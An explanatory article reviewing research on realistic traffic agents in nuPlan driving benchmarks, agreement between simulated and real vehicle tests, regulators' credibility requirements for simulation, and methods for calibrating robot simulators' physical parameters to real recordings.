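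Hagedorn and colleagues cite scores from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge to support their claim that SMART is more realistic. The contest measures how closely simulated traffic resembles Waymo's recordings of real traffic.

| Realism score | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Interaction with other road users | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Position on the road | 0.56 | 0.86 |
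| Overall | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Most of SMART's advantage comes from where its vehicles are on the road. Its advantage in interaction, which matters most for testing a merge, is much smaller. The figures come from published results on Waymo's data, while Hagedorn and colleagues trained their own copy of SMART on nuPlan's data. To make tests repeatable, they had that copy always choose the most likely movement, which removes rarer behaviour such as a driver refusing to let anyone in.

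### Did CaRL learn to rely on IDM traffic?

Hagedorn and colleagues report that CaRL was trained with IDM agents, which makes it the obvious planner to check for behavior that works only with IDM traffic. They tested it on 30 lane-change scenes, ten at each of three traffic densities, from interPlan, an extension of nuPlan that adds vehicles to recorded scenes. Each cell gives the score with IDM and then with SMART.

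| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

In dense traffic, CaRL's score fell from 66 to 29. Hagedorn and colleagues read this as a sign that CaRL is sensitive to the traffic it trained with. In one of their examples, CaRL suddenly changes lanes inside an intersection and causes a collision with a SMART vehicle.

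The explanation is plausible, but these scores don't establish it. CaRL improved with SMART at low and medium density, which would be surprising if it depended heavily on IDM. PlanCNN, which learned from recordings of people, fell even further in dense traffic, from 61 to 0. The samples are also tiny. A serious failure sets a scene's score to zero, so about four or five extra failures in ten scenes would account for CaRL's entire drop. Hagedorn and colleagues add that SMART traffic often makes a lane change impossible in the densest scenes, so even a perfect planner would often fail to make one. Comparing CaRL with a second copy trained with SMART traffic would be a much better test, and they suggest such training as a next step.

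*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives clearer evidence that planners can adapt too closely to their training traffic. The paper's planner was trained by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. On 1,000 highly interactive scenes, it scored 59 when the surrounding traffic used the same policy, but 45 with IDM traffic and 37 with replayed traffic.

Researchers can also design a planner around the traffic rule. In *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a learned model predicts other vehicles' movements, but assuming constant velocity gives better predictions for IDM vehicles. The researchers therefore used constant-velocity predictions to filter out unsafe paths when testing with IDM or replayed traffic. With IDM traffic on Test14-hard, the filter raised the score from 79.6 to 83.0. They left the filter out when testing with SMART because they considered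 SMART closer to human driving.

### Why nuPlan-R found the opposite

In November 2025, a month after Hagedorn and colleagues' study, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also replaced IDM with learned traffic and got very different results. On Test14-hard, the score of Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, had fallen from 68 to 63 with SMART in Hagedorn and colleagues' study. In *nuPlan-R* it rose from 68.8 to 75.7, while the score of the rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3. Peng and colleagues concluded that learned planners are better at interacting with realistic traffic and that rule-based planners had benefited from IDM's simplicity.

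Both teams got nearly the same scores with IDM traffic, so the planners were not the source of the disagreement. The traffic that replaced IDM differed a great deal between the two teams. In Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, SMART controlled all the simulated vehicles. nuPlan-R uses a formula based on distance, relative speed and direction to select the vehicles that interact most with the test car. A learned model controls only those vehicles, and the rest replay the recording.

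Results with fully replayed traffic suggest how much this matters. The table below shows scores on Test14-hard. The replayed-traffic scores come from *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), except Diffusion Planner's, which comes from *Driving is a Game*. The IDM and nuPlan-R scores come from Peng and colleagues, and the SMART scores from Hagedorn and colleagues.

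| Driver of the test car | Replay | nuPlan-R | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 86 | 86 | 69 | 64 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 76 | 69 | 63 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 70 | 73 | 60 | 58 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 67 | 75 | 74 |
| IDM planner | 56 | 57 | 62 | 55 |

The nuPlan-R scores differ from the replay scores by 1.5 points on average and from the IDM scores by 9.7, so as a test of these planners, nuPlan-R is much like plain replay. The recorded human driver's score is especially informative, because a replayed driver does well only if the surrounding traffic moves roughly as it did on the day. The human's score is 22 points lower with SMART than with replay, but almost unchanged with nuPlan-R.

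This would explain most of the reversal. Imitation planners learn from recordings, in which traffic moves as it did when it was recorded. CaRL notes that such planners have trouble adapting from replayed traffic to IDM. Diffusion Planner's score on Val14, for example, drops from 90 to 83 with that change. Replacing IDM with nuPlan-R raises these planners' scores because it brings them most of the way back to their training conditions, while replacing it with SMART lowers their scores because it takes them further from those conditions.

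The choice of scenes also works against PDM-Closed. Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100, on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. If those runs used replayed traffic, some of the low scores would be due to replay itself, for example when a recorded car hit the test car from behind. PDM-Closed would then do badly in any test that resembles replay. On a random selection of scenes, nuPlan-R lowered PDM-Closed's score by only one point, from 91.6 to 90.6, while Diffusion Planner's score still rose by five.

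### Scores that reward copying the recording

Another possible cause is the scoring. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues showed in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (July 2026) that a score can favour planners that imitate the recorded driver. They scored their own planner on 25 rules in 150 recorded scenes with IDM traffic. Two rules measured how far the car strayed from the recorded human's path. A replay of the human's drive gets 100 percent on both by definition, regardless of how well that person drove.

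Compared with the replayed human, the planner scored 10.1 percentage points lower on those two rules and only 0.04 points lower on 16 rules about safety and traffic law. With all 25 rules counted, it lost to the human in 44 scenes and won in 32. With only the 16 rules, it lost in 30 and won in 34. (It did do slightly worse on a few individual safety rules, including staying on the drivable surface, but gains on others cancelled this out.)

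A car can therefore lose points for taking a different but equally safe gap in traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the score changes in both nuPlan studies, because the recorded path becomes harder to follow as traffic becomes more reactive. But it can't easily explain why Diffusion Planner went down in one study and up in the other, since both used the same nuPlan closed-loop score. Hajieghrary and colleagues also acknowledge that this score has no rule that measures distance from the recorded path. Their finding matters more for benchmarks that do include such rules.

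### How could anyone tell which traffic is right?

Learned traffic is not necessarily harder or more realistic than IDM. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, PDM-Closed scored 61 with SMART's learned traffic and 64 with IDM on randomly chosen scenes, but 30 with SMART and 24 with IDM on highly interactive ones. Its lowest score on the interactive scenes was 8, with traffic agents trained to drive cautiously. Slow, hesitant traffic may be particularly hard for a planner that can't change lanes, since the score is zero if the car doesn't reach its goal.

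Learned agents can also drive badly when an outside planner controls the test car. *AutoWorld* (2026) tested this with Nexus, the design on which nuPlan-R's agents are based. The collision rate between the test car and other vehicles was 34.5 percent with a rule-based planner and 38.3 percent with a learned one. Peng and colleagues had measured only 1.75 percent for Nexus in their own set-up. The gap is so large that the two teams probably measured different things, but it leaves the safety of such traffic uncertain.

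Peng and colleagues compared their traffic with recordings, and it matched the real distribution of times to collision much better than IDM did. Any replayed vehicles in that comparison would match the recordings automatically. Hagedorn and colleagues also used a comparison with recordings as their evidence of realism.

Neither study compares its scores with driving on a real road. Hagedorn and colleagues say that SMART narrows the sim-to-real gap, and Peng and colleagues say that nuPlan-R gives a more reliable assessment, but both measured how scores change from one simulator to another. The studies therefore don't show which of Diffusion Planner's scores (69 with IDM, 63 with SMART and 76 in nuPlan-R) is closest to how it would perform in a city.

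More recordings of the same kind would not settle the question, because a recording only shows how other drivers responded to the car that was there. If the planner brakes earlier or takes a different gap than that car did, the simulator has to supply a response that nobody recorded. *AETHER* acknowledges that whether its own reactive traffic matches real driving "is untested".

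## Do simulated driving tests agree with tests on real vehicles?

The studies of learned traffic compared one simulator with another. Other researchers have put the same driving system through the same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle, and the results agree only in part. One team took two tests that a car had failed in simulation and repeated them on a test track, where five of eight runs were also unsafe. In another experiment, a driving system failed one course in simulation but completed it on the real car, and the reverse happened on another course.

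### The six parts of a driving test

Many driving tests are partly simulated and partly real. In their review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts, each of which may be simulated or real:

- *Scenario*: the road and conditions such as the weather.
- *Actors*: other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave.
- *Perception*: the sensors and what they report.
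- *Localisation*: the estimate of the car's own position and motion.
- *Actuation*: the steering, throttle and brakes, and how the vehicle responds to them.
- *Computer and control*: the hardware and software that run the car.

The list omits the planner because its decisions are part of what the test is meant to judge. nuPlan, for example, takes its scenarios from recordings, often uses rule-based traffic agents as actors and leaves out perception.

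Engineers name the common combinations after what they put "in the loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and moving. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software controls a simulated car in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds a physical component, such as the car's control computer. The table compares software-in-the-loop with three kinds of test that use a real car.

| Test mode | What the driving system observes | What moves |
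|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | A simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | A real car |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with simulated objects added | A real car |
| Real-world test | Real sensor data | A real car |

These names don't fully specify which of the six parts are simulated. Two vehicle-in-the-loop tests can differ in this, so a report of such a test needs to list the simulated parts.

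### One small car in four test modes

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared all four modes using a Donkey Car, a small robot car with a camera and a depth sensor. They also built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings.

Their vehicle-in-the-loop test repeats four steps:

1. The simulator generates what the sensors would report from the car's current position.
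2. The driving system uses this to choose a steering and throttle command.
3. The real car carries out the command on the laboratory floor.
4. Motion-capture cameras measure where the car is, and the simulator moves its virtual car to the same place.

In mixed reality, the simulator draws only the added objects, and software lays them over the real camera image. For the depth sensor, the software keeps the nearer of the real and simulated distances at each pixel, so a virtual box hides the real wall behind it.

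The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving in the laboratory, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system finds obstacles by grouping nearby depth readings, plans a path around them and steers along it.

On the easy course, both obstacles stood on straight sections. The hard course used the same track, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room with narrower lane markings and a more cluttered background. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

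| Course and driving system | Software-in-the-loop failures | Vehicle-in-the-loop failures | Mixed-reality failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
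| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Software-in-the-loop testing made the end-to-end system look worse than it was on the hard course and better than it was in the new room. Shifting the simulated scores by a fixed amount could not correct both errors.

The camera images are the likely cause. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked quite different. On a scale where 1 means identical, their structural similarity to real images was 0.21 in the obstacle tests, compared with 0.93 for the mixed-reality images. The system still failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs, which used a real car with simulated images. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulated version of the new room left out the visual changes that confused the network in the real one.

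In another test, the researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed the hard course in all eight runs, as did the simulated one, so the planner and steering could handle the course. The real car had failed earlier because it did not detect obstacles well enough, and the simulated depth sensor was too good to reproduce that problem.

The digital twin also had a steering error. Averaged over several steering commands, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, but the simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions. This is a structural error, because a rule that treats left and right alike can't match both real values. It did not cause failures on this course, but it might on a narrower one.

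The samples are small. If two modes had the same true failure rate, a split of 5 out of 5 against 0 out of 5 would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, 4 out of 8 against 0 out of 8 about one time in thirteen, and 3 out of 3 against 0 out of 3 one time in ten. The false alarms are therefore the best-supported result.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, which is not very surprising because the car, the room and most of the sensor data are real. It needs a physical car and track, so it can't replace thousands of simulated runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their simulator was not fully photorealistic and their courses were simple, which may have made the gap larger than it would be with industrial tools.

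### Repeating simulated failures on a full-size car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested whether failures found in simulation also happen on a track. In the scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

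The team ran 1,294 versions in a simulated copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, and about 2 percent of the versions were unsafe. They then repeated seven versions at the real site, using a Lincoln MKZ driven by the open-source system Apollo, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation. Of the five safe ones, the team picked three because they were close to unsafe versions.

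| Result in simulation | Unsafe track runs | Safe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 tests) | 1 | 14 |

The two tests that had failed in simulation were run eight times on the track. Five of those runs (62.5 percent) were unsafe too, and in one the car hit the dummy. The tests that had been safe in simulation were also safe in 93.3 percent of their track runs. Eight runs of only two tests are weak evidence of how often simulated failures recur in general. The method did work well for finding dangerous situations, since both tests produced at least two unsafe runs. This is useful because track testing takes a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

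The table is weaker evidence that a simulated pass means the car is safe. If its rates held for all 1,294 versions, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes. Most of the unsafe versions would then be ones that the car had passed in simulation. The true number is probably much lower than 85, because the one simulated pass that proved unsafe on the track was a test that the team had deliberately chosen from near the failures. But when nearly every simulated test is a pass, false passes can outnumber simulated failures even if only a small share of passes are false.

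Some of the disagreement came from variation between runs on the track. In five runs of one test, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. One cause may be that the pedestrian dummy was started by hand when a timer ran out.

To reduce the effect of such differences, Fremont and colleagues entered the timings from four track runs into the simulator and ran each simulation five times. They measured the largest gap between two drives, in a unit that combines metres and seconds. The simulated and real drives differed by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations differed from one another by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough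 to guarantee anything about the real car.

They also used Apollo's logs to look for the causes of the six unsafe runs. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first, a fault in its planning.

This may explain why simulated failures recurred in the real tests here but not with the small car's end-to-end system. A planner that keeps changing its decision when a pedestrian hesitates may do so whether the pedestrian is simulated or real, whereas a network that misreads simulated images may drive well with real ones. Two experiments are too few to establish this as a rule.

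### Would a second simulator help?

A developer without a test track might run the same test in several simulators. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites studies in which results for the same driver-assistance system differed between simulators and from reality. It also describes digital siblings, a method that combines predictions from several simulators, and MultiSim, which searches for failures across them.

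When two simulators disagree about whether a car crashes, at least one is wrong about that test. Their agreement is weaker evidence, because both may leave out the same thing, such as the delay before the brakes act, and so pass a car that would hit an obstacle. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the reported benefits of combining simulators don't show that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical tests.

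Even an inaccurate simulator can make a small number of real tests more informative. Sim2Val, another method in the review, does this with a statistical technique called control variates. Suppose a car passes 90 percent of 10,000 simulated scenarios. The developer picks 20 of them at random to repeat on the track, and the car passes 70 percent of those on the track and 80 percent in simulation. The 20 scenarios were evidently harder than average, because the car's simulated pass rate was 10 percentage points lower on them than on the full set. The simplest correction adds those 10 points to the track result, which raises the estimate of the real pass rate from 70 to 80 percent.

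The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real results across scenarios. With plenty of simulated runs and the best choice of correction, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times its value with the track tests alone. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance as much as running about five times as many track tests would, while a correlation of 0.4 is equivalent to running only about a fifth more. The method needs a random sample of scenarios, so it would not work with tests like the seven run by Fremont and colleagues, who chose the scenarios based on their simulated results.

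### What 235 studies measured

For their October 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies. Of these, 103 only tried to reduce the gap, 56 only measured it and 76 did both.

Most of the work concerns the car's surroundings and how the car senses them. The realism of scenarios and actors was a target in 109 studies, perception in 105, the car's own behaviour and motion in 62, and localisation in only 7. Some studies had several targets. In 89 studies, the researchers assessed a simulator or test set-up without testing a driving function in it.

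The measurements fall into four main families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from at least two families, and only three covered all four. Measuring more than one family matters because better images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car only just stops in time. To find out which errors matter, researchers have to trace their effects from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell how many of the 61 studies did this, because a study can measure both images and collisions without testing whether one affects the other.

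The counts also don't measure how large the gap is or how well each method reduces it. Fifteen of the 103 studies that only tried to reduce the gap included no substantive check that their method worked. Several papers may describe the same system, and failed methods are less likely to be published. The search covered only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it missed unpublished testing inside companies.

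Some comparisons with reality don't involve driving a car. In 55 studies, researchers used a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the control were all real, but five of those studies relied on recordings and included no physical experiment.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence that an automated car is safe, but they want manufacturers to show, through a credibility assessment, that the simulation can be trusted for that purpose. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets criteria for judging manufacturers' test results, in particular those from "virtual toolchains", meaning simulators and the software used with them.

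UN guidelines on testing automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones, according to the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the simulator in conditions the comparison didn't cover should justify doing so. For example, if the comparison covered only dry roads, the manufacturer would have to explain why the simulator's results should hold on wet ones.

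As of early December 2026, binding UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles are close to taking effect. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for these vehicles on 24 June. They are a UN Regulation for approving vehicles and a separate global technical regulation. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

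The draft rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A June proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require them to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

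The draft global technical regulation does not set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This allows for different vehicles and uses, but it also leaves assessors to judge how much agreement is enough. Fremont and colleagues' 14 safe runs out of 15 might justify using their simulator to choose track tests, but would be poor grounds for skipping track tests altogether.

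An assessor also has to check which of the six parts a simulated test covers. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests and checks the results against physical ones. In the small-car experiment, giving the planner perfect obstacle positions removed all four of the modular system's real failures, so a pass under those conditions would not have been evidence that the car could detect the obstacles.

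Earlier comparisons between simulated and real tests may also no longer apply after a manufacturer retrains the driving system, changes a sensor or updates the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for research into which comparisons a manufacturer must repeat after each kind of change, since repeating every track test after every software update would remove much of the reason for using a simulator.

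## How are a simulator's physical settings fitted to real measurements?

When a simulated machine moves differently from the real one, an engineer can try to correct the numbers in the simulator's rules, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. Some of these are easy to measure directly, but others are not, such as the friction inside a motor already installed in a robot's knee. In calibration, also called system identification, a program tries many settings in the simulator and keeps the ones that best reproduce recordings of the real machine. In recent work this has cut the errors of real walking robots by a quarter to two thirds, although the settings that best match a recording are not always the true ones.

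### The calibration loop

Most calibration methods follow the same steps:

1. Record the real robot's commands and the motion that results.
2. Choose trial settings and replay the commands in the simulator.
3. Measure the mismatch between the simulated and recorded motions.
4. Choose new settings close to those that gave the smallest mismatch, and return to step 2 until the mismatch stops shrinking.

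The usual measure of mismatch is a sum of squares:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ ‖ f(s_t, a_t; θ) − s_{t+1} ‖²

Here θ is the list of settings, s_t is the recorded state at step t, a_t is the recorded command, and f is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The formula resembles replay error, except that the simulator restarts from the recorded state at every step. Many programs restart it less often. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses random-length clips of up to 2 seconds, cut from longer recordings. Very short clips don't show slow effects, and in long clips the simulated robot drifts away from the recording.

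For step 4, many teams use an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. It needs only the simulator's output, so it works even where contacts make the motion change abruptly. Graphics processors can test thousands of settings at once. *SimVLA* (2026) describes a calibration with 4,096 parallel simulations that takes minutes instead of hours. The calibration accepts settings only if the errors in the joints and in the gripper's position and rotation stay below fixed limits at every time step, so it rejects settings that produce a brief large error even if the average error is low.

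In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) applied the loop to legged robots. They held the robot's body still in the air and swung all its joints back and forth at a gradually rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. They kept the feet off the floor because the robot can't measure the forces from it, and these would distort the fit. For a robot with 12 joints, the program then fitted 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot.

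Walking policies trained with these fitted values worked on three main robots and ten others. Training varied the terrain and the ground friction but not the robot's own dynamics. One robot, ANYmal, used 32 percent less energy per meter walked than with earlier methods. That saving can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the training also used a new reward for saving energy.

### What a recording can reveal

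Suppose a block slides across a table and slows at 3.92 m/s². Friction pulls it back with a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m is the mass and g is 9.81 m/s². Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg, so μ is 3.92 / 9.81, or about 0.4. Because the mass cancels out, a 2-kilogram block and a 200-kilogram block would slow at the same rate, so no number of such recordings can reveal the mass. In technical terms, only the friction coefficient is identifiable from this experiment.

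Pushing the block brings the mass into play. Under a steady horizontal force F, the block accelerates at

a = F/m − μg

A push of 10 N gives an acceleration of 1.08 m/s². That one measurement fixes neither number, because many pairs of values reproduce it exactly:

| Mass | Friction coefficient | Acceleration at 10 N | Acceleration at 20 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.91 | 1.08 m/s² | 11.08 m/s² |
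| 2 kg | 0.40 | 1.08 m/s² | 6.08 m/s² |
| 3 kg | 0.23 | 1.08 m/s² | 4.41 m/s² |

A second push, of 20 N, is enough to find both the mass and the friction. The extra 10 N raises the real block's acceleration by 5 m/s², to 6.08 m/s², so its mass is 2 kg. Without friction, a 10 N push would accelerate a block of that mass at 5 m/s². Friction reduces this by 3.92 m/s², which again gives a coefficient of 0.4.

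The two pushes also have to differ enough. Suppose the engineer's measurement of the increase in acceleration could be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s². With pushes of 10 and 20 N, the estimated mass would be between 1.96 and 2.04 kilograms, but with pushes of 10 and 11 N, it could be anywhere between 1.7 and 2.5 kilograms.

Many different combinations of a robot's physical settings can produce the same motion. Bjelonic and colleagues show that, if friction is ignored, multiplying a joint's inertia, its damping and the gains of its controller by the same factor doesn't change its motion. The gains determine how hard the motor corrects an error in position or speed. Because a recording of the joint's motion can't determine all of these values, the team treats the gains as known and fits only the other settings.

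### Choosing the experiment

With dozens of settings, an engineer can't work out by hand which motions will separate them. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, have the robot learn what to try. Their method uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a recording reveals about unknown settings. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information is approximately

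I = (1/σ²) Σ JᵀJ

where J is a matrix of how much the predicted next state changes when each setting changes slightly. The inverse of I gives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. If an engineer only ever pushes the block with 10 N, I has no inverse, because a change in mass can always cancel the effect of a change in friction.

ASID first trains an exploration policy in simulation, over a range of possible settings, to minimize the sum of the diagonal entries of the inverse Fisher information matrix. The real robot runs this policy once. A program fits the settings to the recording, and the robot then learns the actual task in the corrected simulator. Memmel and colleagues point out that exploring needs a much less accurate simulator than the task does. A robot has to know a ball's mass to hit it to a target, but it can find out the mass by hitting the ball in any direction.

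In one real test, the robot had to balance a rod on a narrow support without knowing how the rod's weight was distributed. It succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts, compared with none of 9 for a policy trained across many random settings without real data. In a version of shuffleboard, where the robot shoots a puck into a target zone, the scores were 7 of 10 and 3 of 10. If the two policies were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred for the rod, and about one time in six for shuffleboard.

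Legged robots can fall over if they explore freely. Sobanbabu and colleagues therefore keep a walking policy that already works and choose only its commands, such as speed and gait, so that the measurements reveal as much as possible about the physical settings. They tested this on a Go2, a four-legged robot, carrying 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its weight. The table shows each error on real tasks as a multiple of the error without calibration.

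| Real task | Wider random settings, no calibration | Calibrated on ordinary motions | Calibrated again on chosen motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The results in the last column used a second round of data, which might have improved them regardless of what the robot did to collect it. For the forward jump, the team also tried a second round with random commands, and the chosen commands still gave a smaller error, 3.6 centimetres on an 85-centimetre jump.

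In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this approach. Fast, violent motion can increase the total information while leaving some settings hard to tell apart. For example, a heavier body with less damping may move almost exactly like a lighter one with more. Their method looks for motions in which each setting has an effect that changes to the others can't reproduce. It also divides each 10-second recording into five parts, so that different parts can reveal different settings.

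In simulated tests, where the true values are known, Shin and colleagues' method of choosing motions estimated 68 settings of a humanoid with an average error of 1.3 percent of the search range, compared with 3.7 percent for Sobanbabu and colleagues' method. For a small drone, an older criterion did better than either. Shin and colleagues also fitted 60 settings of a real K1 humanoid and tested them on new recordings. Prediction error fell by 14.4 percent with motions chosen by their method, 11.9 percent with ordinary walking commands and 10.0 percent with motions chosen by Sobanbabu and colleagues' method. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the settings at all.

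### Why fit a distribution instead of one value?

Several sets of values may fit the same recording, and a policy trained with only one of them may fail if another is correct. The real values can also vary, as friction does across an uneven floor. Since about 2018, researchers have developed methods that fit a distribution of settings, so that a policy can train on many samples from it. These methods are a form of domain randomisation that uses real data to set the range of values.

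**SimOpt**, by Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, starts from an engineer's guess at the average and spread of each setting. A policy trains on random draws from this distribution and then runs three times on the real robot. The same policy runs in thousands of simulations with different settings, and the program compares what the real and simulated robots observed. It then updates the distribution:

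new p = the p with the lowest average mismatch, subject to KL(p ‖ old p) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The limit ε keeps the new settings close to those the policy has trained on, because the policy's behaviour under very different settings would be a poor guide. The policy then trains again, and the cycle repeats.

In one test, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a slanted hole. At first the peg missed. After two updates using six real runs, the robot succeeded in 90 percent of 20 trials. Another arm learned to open a drawer after one update and succeeded in all 20 trials. The method doesn't need the full real state. In the peg test, the comparison used only the arm's joints and the peg's position, so nobody had to track how the rope was bending.

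*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) trains a model on simulated runs before using any real data. It draws many settings at random, simulates a run with each and reduces each run to a few statistics. The model learns to predict, from a run's statistics, a probability distribution over the settings that could have produced it. Given the statistics of a real run, it then returns a distribution over settings for the real machine.

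The distribution can have several peaks. When Ramos and colleagues applied BayesSim to a cart that balances a pole, the distribution showed that the pole could be either long and light or short and heavy. A single best value would have left out one of these possibilities, and an average of the two might have matched neither. But the "real" runs in their tests came from a simulator with known settings, so the tests don't show how well the method works on a real machine.

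**DROPO**, by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, needs only an existing recording, which can come from a person moving the robot's arm by hand. The program tries out an average and a spread for each setting. From each recorded state, it simulates the recorded commands with many draws from this distribution, which gives an average prediction s̄ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread of the predictions. It then scores the real next state s by its log-likelihood:

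L = −½ [ log det Σ + (s − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s̄) ]

The first term penalises spreads that are wider than necessary, and the second penalises predictions that miss the real state by more than their spread explains.

Least squares can't fit a distribution of settings. Suppose a block slides across three parts of a table, and the slides give friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average squared error is lowest when every draw from the fitted distribution is exactly 0.4, because any spread adds error. The likelihood is highest for a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which describes the table better. Tiboni and colleagues explain that, in general, the average mismatch over a distribution can never be lower than the mismatch of its best single setting. They argue that SimOpt avoids this problem because it keeps retraining the policy. A policy trained on too narrow a range would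 usually behave differently on the real robot, which raises the mismatch.

DROPO still needs an engineer to decide how much of the variation is sensor noise. If that estimate is too low, the program widens the distribution of settings to account for the noise, and if it is too high, the distribution shrinks to single values.

Tiboni and colleagues tested DROPO on two real robots. In the first test, an arm hit a hockey puck towards a target, and DROPO fitted 18 settings to five recordings of 7.5 seconds. DROPO did no better than DROID, an earlier method that settles on a single value for each setting, though policies trained with either method beat those trained on arbitrary ranges. The robot can't correct a shot once the puck has left the stick, so there was little to gain from preparing for a range of outcomes.

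In the second test, an arm pushed a box with steel bolts on one side, after calibration on a single 13-second recording. DROPO's policies brought the box closest to its target, within 2 centimetres at best. BayesSim did about as well on average as DROID and the arbitrary ranges, and one version of it put the box's centre of mass well outside the box. (BayesSim normally uses the policy that collected the data, and here a person had guided the arm.)

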